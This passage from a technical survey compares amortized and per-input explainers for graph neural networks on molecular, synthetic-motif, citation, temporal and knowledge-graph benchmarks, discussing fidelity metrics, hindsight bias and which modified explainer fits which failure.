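The variation between GNNs is large enough to account for most of the gap. PGExplainer's lead on molecules also disappears, because GNNExplainer's mean on MUTAG is slightly higher. These results don't show that Luo and colleagues picked a favorable GNN. They describe no such selection, a single GNN can do well by chance, and the GNNs in the two papers have different designs.

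The variation may arise because GNNs with similar accuracy depend on bonds to different degrees. Guerra and colleagues point out that PGExplainer fails if the classifier relies only on node features, as a GNN that just counts nitrogen and oxygen atoms would. BA-2motifs has no informative node features, so every accurate GNN has to use its edges.

Guerra and colleagues applied a modified PGExplainer, which uses hard masks during training, to eight subgraph-based GNNs that differ in how they extract and combine subgraphs. The AUC on the molecules ranged from 0.58 to 0.90. The masks had apparently collapsed for the two GNNs with the lowest scores, where they kept an average of 0% and 2% of the edges.

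Explainers can fail in this way when the model doesn't use edge weights. A standard GIN layer treats each edge as present or absent, so a mask supplied as edge weights has no effect. Guerra and colleagues changed the layer to multiply each message by the edge's weight. Without such a change, or a library function that does the same, the mask doesn't affect the prediction loss, and only the penalties train the explainer.

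### Finding motifs that the GNN hardly uses

The GSAT experiments also come close to testing whether PGExplainer highlights a motif that the GNN ignores. In the Spurious-Motif datasets, a motif determines which of three classes a graph belongs to, but in the training data the rest of the graph also correlates with the class, to a degree set by a parameter $b$. A GNN can learn this shortcut and then fail when the correlation changes. The GIN's test accuracy was 39–40%, compared with 33% for guessing, so it probably relied mainly on the shortcut.

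In the table below, MNIST-75sp consists of handwritten digits converted to graphs of small image patches, with the patches that contain the digit as the correct explanation:

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GraphMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.09 | 0.93 ± 0.08 |
| MUTAG | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.17 | 0.62 ± 0.09 |
| MNIST-75sp | 0.59 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.73 ± 0.06 |
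| Spurious-Motif, $b$ = 0.5 | 0.63 ± 0.01 | 0.70 ± 0.06 | 0.72 ± 0.06 |
| Spurious-Motif, $b$ = 0.7 | 0.62 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.09 | 0.73 ± 0.05 |
| Spurious-Motif, $b$ = 0.9 | 0.59 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.07 |

The two amortized explainers beat GNNExplainer on every dataset except MUTAG, where all three are about equal. GraphMask does at least as well as PGExplainer on five of the six datasets, though most later papers use only PGExplainer as their amortized baseline.

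On Spurious-Motif, though, a higher score isn't clearly better. If the GNN relies on the shortcut, a faithful explainer should highlight the rest of the graph and get a low AUC, and the AUC should fall as the shortcut becomes more reliable. GNNExplainer's score does fall between $b$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 0.9, by more than chance would explain. GraphMask's fall is within about two standard errors, and PGExplainer's score doesn't fall. This supports the suspicion that a shared explainer gains part of its AUC by learning what motifs look like, but it doesn't prove that the masks are unfaithful, because the GNN may still respond to the motif to some extent.

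### Scores that use only the model's output

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared the same three explainers on citation networks instead of motif benchmarks. Each node is a document, and the GNN predicts its topic. The GNNs were a two-layer GCN, a two-layer graph attention network (GAT), which weights each neighbor, and GCNII, a variant of the GCN with 16 to 64 layers.

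In the table, fidelity is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the explanation's edges are removed, so higher is better. The change in accuracy, in percentage points, compares the GNN's accuracy on the explanation alone with its accuracy on the full graph. Both are averages over explanations that discard 50% to 95% of the edges:

| Network and GNN | Fidelity: GNNExplainer | GraphMask | PGExplainer | Change in accuracy: GNNExplainer | GraphMask | PGExplainer |
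|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.22 | −27 | −2 | −48 |
| Cora, GAT | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.20 | −22 | −1 | −35 |
| Cora, GCNII | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.11 | +2 | −16 | 0 |
| Pubmed, GCN | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.10 | −9 | −3 | −18 |
| Pubmed, GAT | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −9 | −1 | −22 |
| Pubmed, GCNII | 0.18 | 0.58 | – | −3 | −9 | – |

PGExplainer has the lowest fidelity in all five cases it completed, and it ran out of memory in the sixth. It also loses the most accuracy on the GCN and the GAT. The paper doesn't report penalty weights or any tuning for the individual networks, so poor settings may have contributed to these results.

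Li and colleagues tested GraphMask and PGExplainer with one explainer trained for all inputs and with a new one trained for each input. GraphMask did better when trained per input, and they report those scores, so its success here doesn't show that amortization works. PGExplainer did about equally well either way.

This seems to contradict the star-graph experiment, in which the amortized GraphMask was far better, but the two evaluations reward different masks. Li and colleagues' main measure, explanation confidence, is

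$$EC = 1 - \frac{|P(Y=c \mid G) - P(Y=c \mid G_S)|}{P(Y=c \mid G)}$$

where $c$ is the class predicted on the full graph $G$, and $G_S$ is the explanation. For each input they find the smallest explanation that reaches a given confidence, from 0.50 to 0.95, and report the share of edges it leaves out. In the star with nine edges, the one-edge mask leaves out 89% and the correct seven-edge mask only 22%. If the GNN is equally sure of its answer on both, this measure prefers the one-edge mask. A per-input search that suffers from hindsight bias will therefore do well.

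GraphMask may also benefit from how edges are counted. It can close second-layer gates that don't lead to the target node without changing the prediction. If the count includes both layers, this makes its explanations look smaller but doesn't make them more informative.

The measure can also be negative when there are many classes, although Li and colleagues state that it always lies between 0 and 1. This happens when masking the graph makes the GNN much more confident. If the probability rises from 0.4 to 0.95, the measure is −0.375.

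Their comparison has no random baseline either. This is a serious gap because random edges did well in the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, both on faithfulness and on preserving the GNN's fairness or unfairness between groups of people.

Retraining is another way to test a mask without ground truth. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) removes the edges that an explainer selects, trains a new GNN on what remains and compares its accuracy with the original GNN's. Across seven explainers and six datasets, accuracy stayed high without those edges. The explainers may have chosen the wrong edges, or the new GNN may have learned from evidence that the original never used. For example, removing the bonds of a nitro group from a molecule leaves a nitrogen and two oxygens, which a new GNN could count. Retraining therefore tests how much information the remaining data contains, so it can't replace a test on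 the frozen GNN.

### Two molecular datasets

Both kinds of score are available for two molecular datasets with simpler chemistry than MUTAG. In Benzene, the GNN predicts whether a molecule contains a benzene ring. In Alkane-Carbonyl, it predicts whether a molecule contains both an unbranched alkane chain and a carbonyl group (C=O). Wizwand, a website that collects scores from papers, lists results dated November 2024 on its pages *Graph Explanation on Benzene* and *Graph Explanation on Alkane-Carbonyl*. Because these scores are secondhand, it is safer to check them against the original publication before relying on them.

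"Overlap" compares the explanation with the known chemical group. Fid+ measures how much the prediction worsens when the explanation is removed, so higher is better. Fid− measures how much it worsens when only the explanation remains, so lower is better. SubgraphX searches for a connected subgraph separately for each input.

| Explainer | Benzene: overlap | Fid+ | Fid− | Alkane-Carbonyl: overlap | Fid+ | Fid− |
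|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.1 | 0.437 | 0.436 | 4.1 | 0.253 | 0.255 |
| PGExplainer | 4.8 | 0.211 | 0.504 | 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.382 |
| GNNExplainer | 14.3 | 0.499 | 0.106 | 4.1 | 0.304 | 0.092 |
| SubgraphX | 13.3 | 0.290 | 0.274 | 4.1 | 0.188 | 0.149 |

On Benzene, PGExplainer ranks last among the six listed methods on all three measures and does worse than random. On Alkane-Carbonyl, it ranks second by a tiny margin on overlap with the chemical groups, ahead of GNNExplainer, but last on both measures that use the GNN's output.

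The comparison with random masks may understate PGExplainer's performance, because its masks may be smaller. The random masks have almost the same Fid+ and Fid− on each dataset, as one would expect if they keep half of the molecule, since the parts kept and removed are then both random halves. If PGExplainer's masks are smaller, removing them changes the prediction less and keeping only them changes it more, even if PGExplainer chooses no worse than chance. A smaller mask also tends to overlap less with a whole ring. A random baseline with the same number of atoms or bonds as each PGExplainer mask would show whether size explains the difference.

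### Choices particular to molecules

Averaging the scores of a bond's two directions before or after the sigmoid can change how bonds rank. Suppose PGExplainer gives one bond logits of 6 and −2 and another bond 1.5 in both directions. The first bond ranks higher by average logit (2 against 1.5), but the second ranks higher by average keep probability (0.82 against 0.56). The sensible choice is whichever average the explainer used in training. DIG and DGL average after the sigmoid.

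With GraphMask, a gate may be open from the nitrogen to the ring carbon and closed in the other direction. Keeping the bond if either gate is open avoids hiding a message that the prediction depends on. However, merging reopens gates that GraphMask had closed, so one should rerun the GNN with the merged mask before reporting how well that mask preserves the prediction. Drawing arrows instead of plain lines would avoid the merging, though few chemists are used to reading molecules this way.

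The number of bonds to show, $K$, is harder to set for molecules than for planted motifs, which all have the same size. A molecule with one nitro group has two N–O bonds to find, and one with two nitro groups has four. If the explanation always shows five bonds, at most 40% of them can be correct for the first molecule and 80% for the second. Showing a fixed percentage of the molecule's bonds doesn't help, because the size of a toxic group doesn't grow with the molecule. Setting $K$ to the true number of bonds is fine for a benchmark but impossible when the toxic groups are unknown.

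A good ranking doesn't determine $K$ either. On BA-2motifs, Guerra and colleagues' PGExplainer baseline had an AUC of 0.99 but kept only 12% of the edges, although the motifs make up around 20%. On the molecules it kept 30%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so a threshold that suits one run could keep almost none of the molecule, or most of it, in another. Li and colleagues instead choose $K$ separately for each molecule, adding bonds in order of rank until the GNN's prediction is close enough to its original one. This gives the smallest sufficient set under that ranking, so the deletion test from earlier is worth adding to check whether the rejected bonds matter too.

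Molecules without an expected group need separate treatment. Luo and colleagues' AUC leaves them out. An overlap score can include them but is unhelpful, because any bond or atom in the explanation counts as wrong, which can lower an average considerably. For example, if a molecule has 20 atoms and one benzene ring, a random mask that keeps ten atoms contains three ring atoms on average. If overlap is the number of shared atoms divided by the number in either set, it is about 3/13, or 23%. If half of the dataset has no ring and scores zero, the average falls to 12%. That is close to the 11.1 in the Benzene table, though this could be a coincidence.

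It is better to report results separately for three sets of molecules: those the GNN labels mutagenic that contain a known group, those it labels mutagenic that don't, and those it labels harmless. Only the first set has known groups to score the explanations against. In the second, deleting the highlighted bonds should change the prediction more often than deleting random ones. In the third, there may be nothing to highlight, so the most informative check is whether the explainer still highlights nitro groups.

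The third set also requires a choice between training on one class and training on all. PGExplainer allows either, because its objective sums over any chosen set of inputs. Suppose keeping a certain kind of bond reduces the prediction loss by 0.08 in mutagenic molecules and by nothing in harmless ones, and the size penalty is 0.05 per bond. An explainer trained only on mutagens keeps the bond, because 0.08 is more than 0.05. If the training set contains equal numbers of both classes and the shared network can't distinguish them, keeping the bond in one molecule of each class reduces the prediction loss by 0.08 but adds 0.10 in penalties, so the explainer drops it everywhere.

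Training on mutagens alone avoids this, but the resulting explainer has not been trained on harmless predictions and may highlight the same chemical groups whatever the GNN predicts. A laboratory that only wants to know why molecules trigger a warning can train on those that the GNN labels mutagenic. If it also wants to explain harmless predictions, training a second explainer for them is safer than relying on one size penalty for both.

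### A learned guide for temporal graphs

Research on temporal graphs has also tested whether a learned component is responsible for an explainer's reported gain. A temporal graph is a sequence of events, such as users editing Wikipedia pages, and the GNN predicts a later event from earlier ones. Xia and colleagues (2023) introduced T-GNNExplainer in *Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework*. It looks for the earlier events that led to a prediction. Its explorer runs a tree search over sets of events and tests them on the GNN, and its navigator, a network trained in advance, directs the search toward promising events. They reported improvements of up to about 50% in the area under the fidelity–sparsity curve, which measures how well explanations of different sizes preserve the prediction.

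Two groups repeated the experiments. *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework”* used the original code with minor adjustments and added a dataset of online courses. T-GNNExplainer was best on some measures but not all, and the results were "less pronounced than claimed". PBONE, a baseline that perturbs one event at a time and needs less computation, could be competitive. Hamar, Krastev and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework*, confirmed that T-GNNExplainer beats the baselines on nearly all datasets and measures.

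Hamar and colleagues also compared navigators. One of them is the same trained network as their PGExplainer baseline, with shared weights, so their results show what this network achieves alone and as a guide. Another navigator needs no training and simply compares the GNN's output vectors by their dot product. The areas under the curve appear in the code repository, m-krastev's *[RE] Explaining Temporal Graph Models through an Explorer-Navigator Framework*, for two temporal GNNs, TGAT and TGN (higher is better):

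| GNN and dataset | PGExplainer alone | Search with PGExplainer as navigator | Search with dot product | PBONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGAT, Wikipedia | −0.322 | 0.842 | 0.469 | 0.537 |
| TGAT, Reddit | 0.210 | 0.720 | 0.713 | 0.347 |
| TGAT, Simulated 1 | −0.411 | 1.143 | 0.598 | 0.862 |
| TGAT, Simulated 2 | −0.821 | 0.444 | 0.596 | 0.874 |
| TGN, Wikipedia | −0.011 | 1.467 | 0.398 | 0.751 |
| TGN, Reddit | −2.313 | 1.770 | 0.654 | 0.138 |
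| TGN, Simulated 1 | −0.419 | 0.680 | 0.371 | 0.432 |
| TGN, Simulated 2 | −2.179 | −1.056 | −1.285 | −0.616 |

The learned navigator beats the dot product in seven of the eight cases, so training helps, although the advantage on Reddit with TGAT is negligible. A second learned navigator, which follows the paper's description more strictly, beats the dot product in only five. PBONE wins on the second simulated dataset with both GNNs. The repository's table gives no spread between runs, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. Percentage gains also mean little for a measure that can be zero or negative.

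PGExplainer alone is worse than the other three in every row, even though the same weights give good results when used as a navigator. This is probably because the search runs the GNN on each set of events it tries, so it can reject a poor suggestion, whereas PGExplainer alone returns its ranking untested. Something similar should be possible for molecules. For example, PGExplainer could shortlist ten bonds and a search could then test combinations of them on the GNN, though this would lose some of the speed that made amortization attractive.

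## Choosing a modified explainer when the basic one fails

Using PGExplainer only to guide a search filters out its bad suggestions but doesn't change the explainer itself. Several later methods change how it is trained, and each suits a particular fault. Some failures have simpler causes that no new method fixes, so these are worth ruling out before switching. If the mask collapsed under a heavy size penalty, the penalty needs to be lowered, and if a GNN layer ignores edge weights, the layer needs to be corrected.

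### Masks too generic for one input

PGExplainer uses the same network for molecules that the GNN labels mutagenic and for those it labels harmless. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Multi-Grained Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced ReFine, which trains a separate explainer for each predicted class and then adjusts it to each input. Each explainer has its own small GNN to compute node vectors, followed by an MLP that scores edges as in PGExplainer. The training loss adds a contrastive term for pairs of masked graphs with predicted classes $c_1$ and $c_2$:

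$$(-1)^{\mathbb{1}(c_1=c_2)}\,\log\big(1+e^{h_1^\top h_2}\big)$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are vectors that summarize the two masked graphs. The sign is negative for graphs of the same class, so the loss falls as their vectors become more alike, and positive for graphs of different classes. Rewarding similarity within a class may be unhelpful for mutagens, since one molecule may be mutagenic because of NH2 and another because of NO2.

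The second stage, fine-tuning, takes about 20 steps per input. It samples a fixed number of edges according to their scores, removes the rest and adjusts the explainer so that the GNN makes the same prediction on the remaining subgraph. This also narrows the gap between the soft masks used in training and the hard subgraphs shown as explanations.

Wang and colleagues ran the GNN on the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the edges, and averaged how often it returned the target prediction:

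| Explainer | Score, molecules | Score, MNIST digits | Seconds per molecule | Seconds per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.895 | 0.535 | 2.03 | 0.637 |
| PGExplainer | 0.631 | 0.504 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| ReFine, no contrastive term or fine-tuning | 0.888 | 0.526 | – | – |
| ReFine, no fine-tuning | 0.945 | 0.587 | – | – |
| ReFine | 0.955 | 0.636 | 0.821 | 0.535 |

The paper's own tables call the version without fine-tuning "ReFine-FT", which is easy to misread.

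Wang and colleagues describe ReFine as computationally comparable to PGExplainer, but fine-tuning makes it 27 times slower than PGExplainer on molecules and only 2.5 times faster than GNNExplainer. For 100,000 molecules, PGExplainer would take 50 minutes, ReFine 23 hours and GNNExplainer 56 hours. Without fine-tuning, ReFine should take about as long as PGExplainer if the explainers have the same design. On molecules, this version already achieves 97% of full ReFine's improvement over PGExplainer, so fine-tuning would be hard to justify there.

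On the digits, fine-tuning contributes more, but ReFine then takes 84% as long as GNNExplainer. The gains published for individual sizes are also larger than the average gain. Accuracy rose from 41.4% to 71.4% with 40% of the edges, and from 61.4% to 82.0% with 60%. These two gains account for the whole rise in the average over ten sizes, so fine-tuning must have helped little, or done harm, at other sizes.

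The molecular GNN had a test accuracy of 100%, compared with 87% for Luo and colleagues' GNN on the same dataset. The molecular GNN may have been trained on some of the test molecules, so the scores may not hold for an ordinary GNN.

ReFine doesn't remove hindsight bias and may increase it. It chooses an explainer by predicted class, which gives the explainer access to the outcome, and then fine-tunes the explainer to find a small subgraph that preserves the known prediction. ReFine, like the shared explainer with look-ahead in the star-graph task, could leave out all the blue edges and still score well on Wang and colleagues' measure. The deletion test from earlier is therefore especially important for ReFine.

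### Masked graphs unlike the training data

A GNN trained on complete molecules was not trained on fragments with three bonds among otherwise isolated atoms. If it misclassifies such a fragment, the loss penalizes the explainer even when the mask is right. Before training an explainer, one can measure the GNN's sensitivity to missing edges by removing edges at random and comparing the GNN with a second one trained on graphs thinned this way.

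*RAW-Explainer* includes this comparison for four knowledge graphs, where the GNN predicts missing facts. The score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer:

| Knowledge graph | Original GNN, all edges | Original GNN, 10% removed | Second GNN, all edges | Second GNN, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL-995 | 0.462 | 0.130 | 0.472 | 0.455 |
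| WN18RR | 0.551 | 0.437 | 0.553 | 0.496 |
| YAGO3-10 | 0.578 | 0.514 | 0.572 | 0.532 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.422 | 0.402 | 0.427 | 0.412 |

Random removal also deletes edges that the prediction needs, so some decline is expected. However, the second GNN still scores 0.455 on the thinned NELL-995 graph, so most of the evidence must still be there, and the original GNN's drop to 0.130 comes mainly from the unfamiliar input. The problem is slight on FB15k-237.

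Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023), in *MixupExplainer*, fill the gap that the mask leaves with part of another graph. The usual loss compares the label $Y$ with the GNN's output on the explanation $G^*$ alone. Theirs adds a second subgraph $G^\Delta$:

$$CE\big(Y, f(G^*)\big) \;\longrightarrow\; CE\big(Y, f(G^* + G^\Delta)\big)$$

The justification is that $H(Y \mid G^*, G^\Delta) = H(Y \mid G^*)$ if $G^\Delta$ adds no information about the label. In theory the goal is therefore unchanged, while the GNN receives a graph of more familiar size. To obtain $G^\Delta$, the method picks another graph $b$ at random, explains it with the same explainer and keeps what the explanation leaves out. With $A_b$ for the edges of $b$, the mixed mask is

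$$M^{\text{mix}} = M_a + (A_b - M_b)$$

Suppose graphs $a$ and $b$ have the same five nodes. Graph $a$ contains a triangle (1, 2, 3), graph $b$ contains a square (2, 3, 4, 5), and these motifs determine their classes. A fairly good explainer might produce these invented values:

| Edge | Mask of $a$ | Mask of $b$ | Remainder of $b$ | Mixed graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.9 | no edge | 0 | 0.9 |
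| 1–3 | 0.9 | no edge | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2–3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3–4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4–5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2–5 | no edge | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1–5 | no edge | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The explanation of $a$ alone has a total weight of 3.0. The mixture has a total weight of 4.7, close to the five edges of the original graph, and the triangle still stands out. But the weight of edge 2–3 exceeds 1, which amplifies the message sent along it. The mixture also contains a weak second triangle (1, 2, 5) that neither graph had.

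The method depends on an explainer that is already reasonably good. Early in training, when all mask values are near 0.5, the square from $b$ has about as much weight in the mixture as the triangle from $a$, and the GNN may respond to either. Choosing $b$ at random makes it independent of $a$'s label, but leftover evidence in $b$ can still change the GNN's output.

When applied to molecules, this method can produce chemically impossible compounds. The formula above keeps the atoms of $a$, so a bond from $b$ could join two oxygens of a nitro group. Zhang and colleagues extend the method to graphs with different nodes, but joining random pieces of two molecules can still produce an impossible compound. The counterfactual masking method mentioned earlier avoids this problem.

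Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 35.5% in AUC, which measures how well the masks recover known motifs. They expect the largest benefit on real data such as MUTAG, where small changes can push a graph across the boundary between classes. Graphs in simple synthetic datasets often lie far from that boundary.

*Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) introduced ProxyExplainer, which learns to generate the filler instead of borrowing it. ProxyExplainer keeps the explanation and passes the rest of the graph through a variational graph autoencoder, a network that compresses a graph into random variables and reconstructs a variation of it. A penalty keeps these variables close to a standard normal distribution. Training alternates between several updates to the generator and one update to the explainer.

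The filler now comes from the same graph, so it should fit better than a random piece of another one. But the generator can also restore what the mask removed. If the explainer misses a nitro group and the generator reconstructs it, the GNN still predicts "mutagenic", so the omission doesn't raise the loss. One can check for this by generating several fillers with the explanation left out and testing whether the GNN still predicts the original class. Work on this fault continues, and *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses both methods as baselines.

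### Replacing the evaluator

*RAW-Explainer* keeps the masked graph unchanged but replaces the GNN that evaluates it. The replacement trains on graphs with randomly missing edges, with edges farther from the query entity more likely to be missing. Its weights stay fixed while the explainer trains. A random-walk term rewards edges in the region that walks from the query tend to visit, which makes explanations more connected. With 1,000 edges on WN18RR, PGExplainer's explanations have 8.7 separate pieces on average, compared with 1.4 for RAW-Explainer's.

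The experiments support the random walk much more strongly than the new evaluator. These are MRR scores on WN18RR when the original GNN receives only the explanation:

| Version | 25 edges | 50 edges | 100 edges | 1,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-Explainer | 0.455 | 0.489 | 0.499 | 0.521 |
| With the original GNN as evaluator | 0.454 | 0.479 | 0.494 | 0.521 |
| Without the random walk | 0.420 | 0.436 | 0.446 | 0.435 |
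| Random walk alone, same settings | 0.457 | 0.483 | 0.498 | 0.521 |

Changing the evaluator changes the result by at most 0.010. The random walk alone, with no trained mask, comes within 0.006 of the full method at every size tested. This ablation would be more informative on NELL-995, where missing edges degrade the original GNN's predictions most.

RAW-Explainer also trains its masks to preserve the correct answer, even where the GNN predicts something else. Its main results therefore measure how well the masks identify facts that support the correct answer, and a mask can score well without describing the GNN. When the explained model was a different GNN, RED-GNN, a random walk that uses nothing from the model beat RAW-Explainer at five of seven sizes on WN18RR and tied at one.

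RAW-Explainer takes about three times as long as PGExplainer to explain the test queries but is 5 to 13 times faster than GNNExplainer. If the thinning test shows a large gap, a second evaluator is worth trying, as long as the final check uses the original GNN. Otherwise, the mask may describe the second evaluator instead of the original GNN.

### Several motifs and a scorer with a short view

In *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, Huang, Shirani and Luo (2023) studied what PGExplainer can't express because its scorer is local and can't take account of distant atoms. Suppose a molecule is mutagenic if it contains a nitro group or an amino group (NH2), and the two are far apart when both occur. The scorer has to highlight whichever group is present in molecules that contain only one. It must then also highlight both when both are present, because neither group's score depends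 on whether the other is there.

In their theorem, the best explanation in this case is a single motif, so a local scorer is suboptimal. The proof sketch relies on limiting the average number of edges to the size of the largest motif. This step doesn't hold for every dataset. For example, if there are two groups, each with two bonds and each occurring in 40% of molecules, showing every group present takes 1.6 bonds on average, which is below the limit of 2.

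The theorem's relevance also depends on what the reader wants. Either group alone is enough for the prediction, so only removing both changes the prediction. A chemist redesigning the molecule needs to see both groups, and the local scorer is more useful for that.

Huang and colleagues' remedy, K-FactExplainer, trains $k$ MLPs that each score every edge. Another MLP reads the vectors of all nodes and assigns each scorer a weight $p_t$. The keep probability of an edge is the weighted average

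$$\bar{\omega}_{ij} = \sum_{t=1}^{k} p_t\,\omega_{ij}^{t}$$

One scorer could specialize in nitro groups and another in amino groups, with weights determining how much each contributes. But averaging their outputs before sampling can mix bonds from the two groups. If both scorers have a weight of 0.5, all four bonds get a probability of 0.5, and independent sampling selects both bonds of one group and neither of the other only one time in eight. Sampling a scorer first and then using only its mask would avoid this mixing.

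Huang and colleagues built 1,000 graphs with two possible motifs per class and measured what share of the best-covered motif appeared among the top-ranked edges. PGExplainer covered 43%, and K-FactExplainer covered 44% with one scorer, 62% with two and 71% with three. The AUC rose much less, from 0.755 to 0.789, because it doesn't specifically measure how completely one motif is covered.

The results on MUTAG fit the theory less well. Two motifs should need at most two scorers, but the AUC with two was 0.801, below PGExplainer's 0.843 in the same experiments. The AUC rose to 0.895 with three scorers and 0.915 with 60, while its standard deviation fell from 0.105 with two to 0.010 with 60. The improvement may come from averaging many networks, which reduces the effect of a bad training run.

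Huang and colleagues also attribute some gains to information that the GNN loses when it combines messages into short vectors. Increasing the vectors from 20 to 80 numbers removed the benefit of extra scorers on BA-Community, but the AUC stayed near 0.90, below the 0.952 that 60 scorers achieved with the shorter vectors. Lost information therefore can't be the whole explanation. Their BA-2motifs result needs caution because the main comparison lists 0.821, but the detailed results don't exceed 0.588 for any number of scorers.

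Using several scorers adds little time. Explaining a molecule took 2.5 ms with PGExplainer, 2.9 ms with three scorers and 5.8 ms with 60. Three scorers are a sensible first attempt when masks keep showing fragments of several groups.

### Other training signals

Gem, which Lin, Lan and Li introduced in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2021), computes its training targets in advance. It deletes one edge at a time, records how much the GNN's loss changes and builds a target subgraph from the edges with the largest effects. A graph autoencoder then learns to reproduce these targets. The explainer learns from actual deletions, whereas PGExplainer's soft masks rarely remove an edge completely. Computing the targets for all of MUTAG takes about 133,000 runs of the GNN, roughly as many as 30 epochs of PGExplainer. However, single deletions miss redundant evidence. If either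 of two nitro groups is enough for the prediction, deleting any one bond may have almost no effect, and the target may omit both groups.

TAGE, from *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* (Xie, Katariya and colleagues, 2022), explains a GNN that serves several tasks. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Empower Post-hoc Graph Explanations with Information Bottleneck*, note that task-specific explainers can't handle a pretrained GNN whose later tasks are unavailable. TAGE trains its explainer on the GNN's vectors instead of a classifier's output. When a task arrives, a second component identifies which entries of the vector matter for it, and the explainer highlights the corresponding edges. A laboratory that predicts ten kinds of toxicity from one pretrained GNN could use one explainer for all of them. Errors in either component affect the final mask, so each task still needs a separate faithfulness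 check.

Some tasks need a new loss because they involve two graphs. *NAEx* (Saxena, Khan and Chandra, 2025) explains models that match nodes across networks, such as one person's accounts on two sites. It uses one PGExplainer-style scorer for both networks and adds a loss term that makes the two explanations similar. The similarity makes the explanations easier to compare, but it can also make the model appear to have relied on matching evidence when it didn't.

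### Training the model and the explainer together

GSAT, the GNN with a built-in explainer from the earlier comparison, belongs to what Yin, Li and colleagues, in *Train Once and Explain Everywhere*, call intrinsic interpretable GNNs. GSAT trains the edge scorer and the classifier together on the true labels, with random edge masks between them. A penalty pulls each keep probability $p$ towards a preset value $r$:

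$$p \log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.7$, the penalty on an edge is 0 at a probability of 0.7, 0.36 at 1 and 1.20 at 0. Unimportant edges therefore settle near 0.7, and important ones rise above it. The usual threshold of 0.5 would keep nearly every edge, so edges need to be ranked instead.

PGExplainer looks for a mask that describes a given GNN, whereas GSAT trains a new GNN along with its masks, and the new GNN may use different evidence. Suppose the deployed GNN relies on chlorine instead of the nitro group, as in the earlier example. GSAT, trained on the same molecules, might learn to use the nitro group. Its mask could be faithful to the new GNN and reassure a toxicologist, while the deployed GNN still depends on chlorine. Starting GSAT from the deployed GNN's weights doesn't solve this, because training changes them.

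Two models with similar accuracy can still behave differently. Two GNNs with an accuracy of 0.87 and independent errors would disagree on 23% of molecules. *RAW-Explainer* gives a related reason for keeping the evaluator frozen: a model trained alongside the masks can learn to rely on edges even when their mask values are low.

Joint training makes sense when a team can still choose its model. The team should then test and deploy the GNN that GSAT produces. It can't use GSAT to audit a model already in service.

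### Exact outputs and stable rankings

*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (August 2026) explains a detector called StrGNN, which uses five successive snapshots of a network. One mask scores edges and another scores snapshots. Fully open masks leave the detector's output unchanged, apart from rounding error of about $10^{-7}$.

This guarantee ensures that adding the explainer doesn't damage detection, but it isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful, because an explainer that assigned random scores would also satisfy it. The guarantee covers only the case where the mask is fully open, and an explanation closes part of the mask.

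To make explanations necessary as well as sufficient, the training loss includes what happens when the explanation is removed. For edges, its main terms are

$$\ell(m) + \lambda_s \max\big(0,\; \kappa - \ell(1-m)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the detector's original prediction. The first term is low if the explanation alone preserves the prediction. The second disappears once removing the explanation makes $\ell$ at least $\kappa$. With the chosen $\kappa = 2$, the probability has to fall to 0.135. Removing all the evidence lowers it by only 0.326, however, and a two-class prediction starts at 0.5 or more. The target therefore seems out of reach for a typical input, and the term keeps pushing throughout training.

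A similar term for snapshots has a clearer benefit. The study compares the effect of removing the chosen snapshot with that of removing a random one, so a choice no better than random scores about 1. The term raised this score from 1.08 to 1.60. Optimizing a mask for each input scored 0.84.

The simple gradient method from the earlier comparison, which multiplies each input by its gradient, is hard to beat, though:

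| Explainer | Edge characterization | Snapshot score | Stability | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.201 | 0.97 | 0.002 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.340 | 1.84 | 0.405 | 1.79 ms |
| Amortized, sufficiency only | 0.209 | 1.08 | 0.863 | 0.63 ms |
| Amortized, full loss | 0.286 | 1.60 | 0.913 | 0.66 ms |

The gradient method has the better mean on both quality measures, although the differences are within the amortized explainer's variation between seeds. Amortization saves less than two seconds over the 1,653 test interactions. The amortized explainer's main advantage is stability, meaning that its edge rankings change less when the input changes slightly. But the version trained only for sufficiency is also very stable, even though its edge explanations are barely better than random. An analyst who needs consistent rankings may value stability, but only after the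 explainer has beaten both random masks and gradients.

The study also found an error in StrGNN's released code that scrambled the time axis, so the model's steps didn't correspond to snapshots. Any earlier explanation of which snapshot mattered would have been meaningless. Checking the model's inputs takes less work than replacing the explainer.

### From fault to method

| Observed fault | Candidate | Main cost or risk |
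|---|---|---|
| Masks suit the dataset but miss what matters in one input | ReFine, at first without fine-tuning | One explainer per class; fine-tuning is 27 times slower than PGExplainer on molecules and invites hindsight bias |
| The GNN fails on thinned graphs that still contain the evidence | MixupExplainer | A second graph to explain at each step; leftover evidence can mislead |
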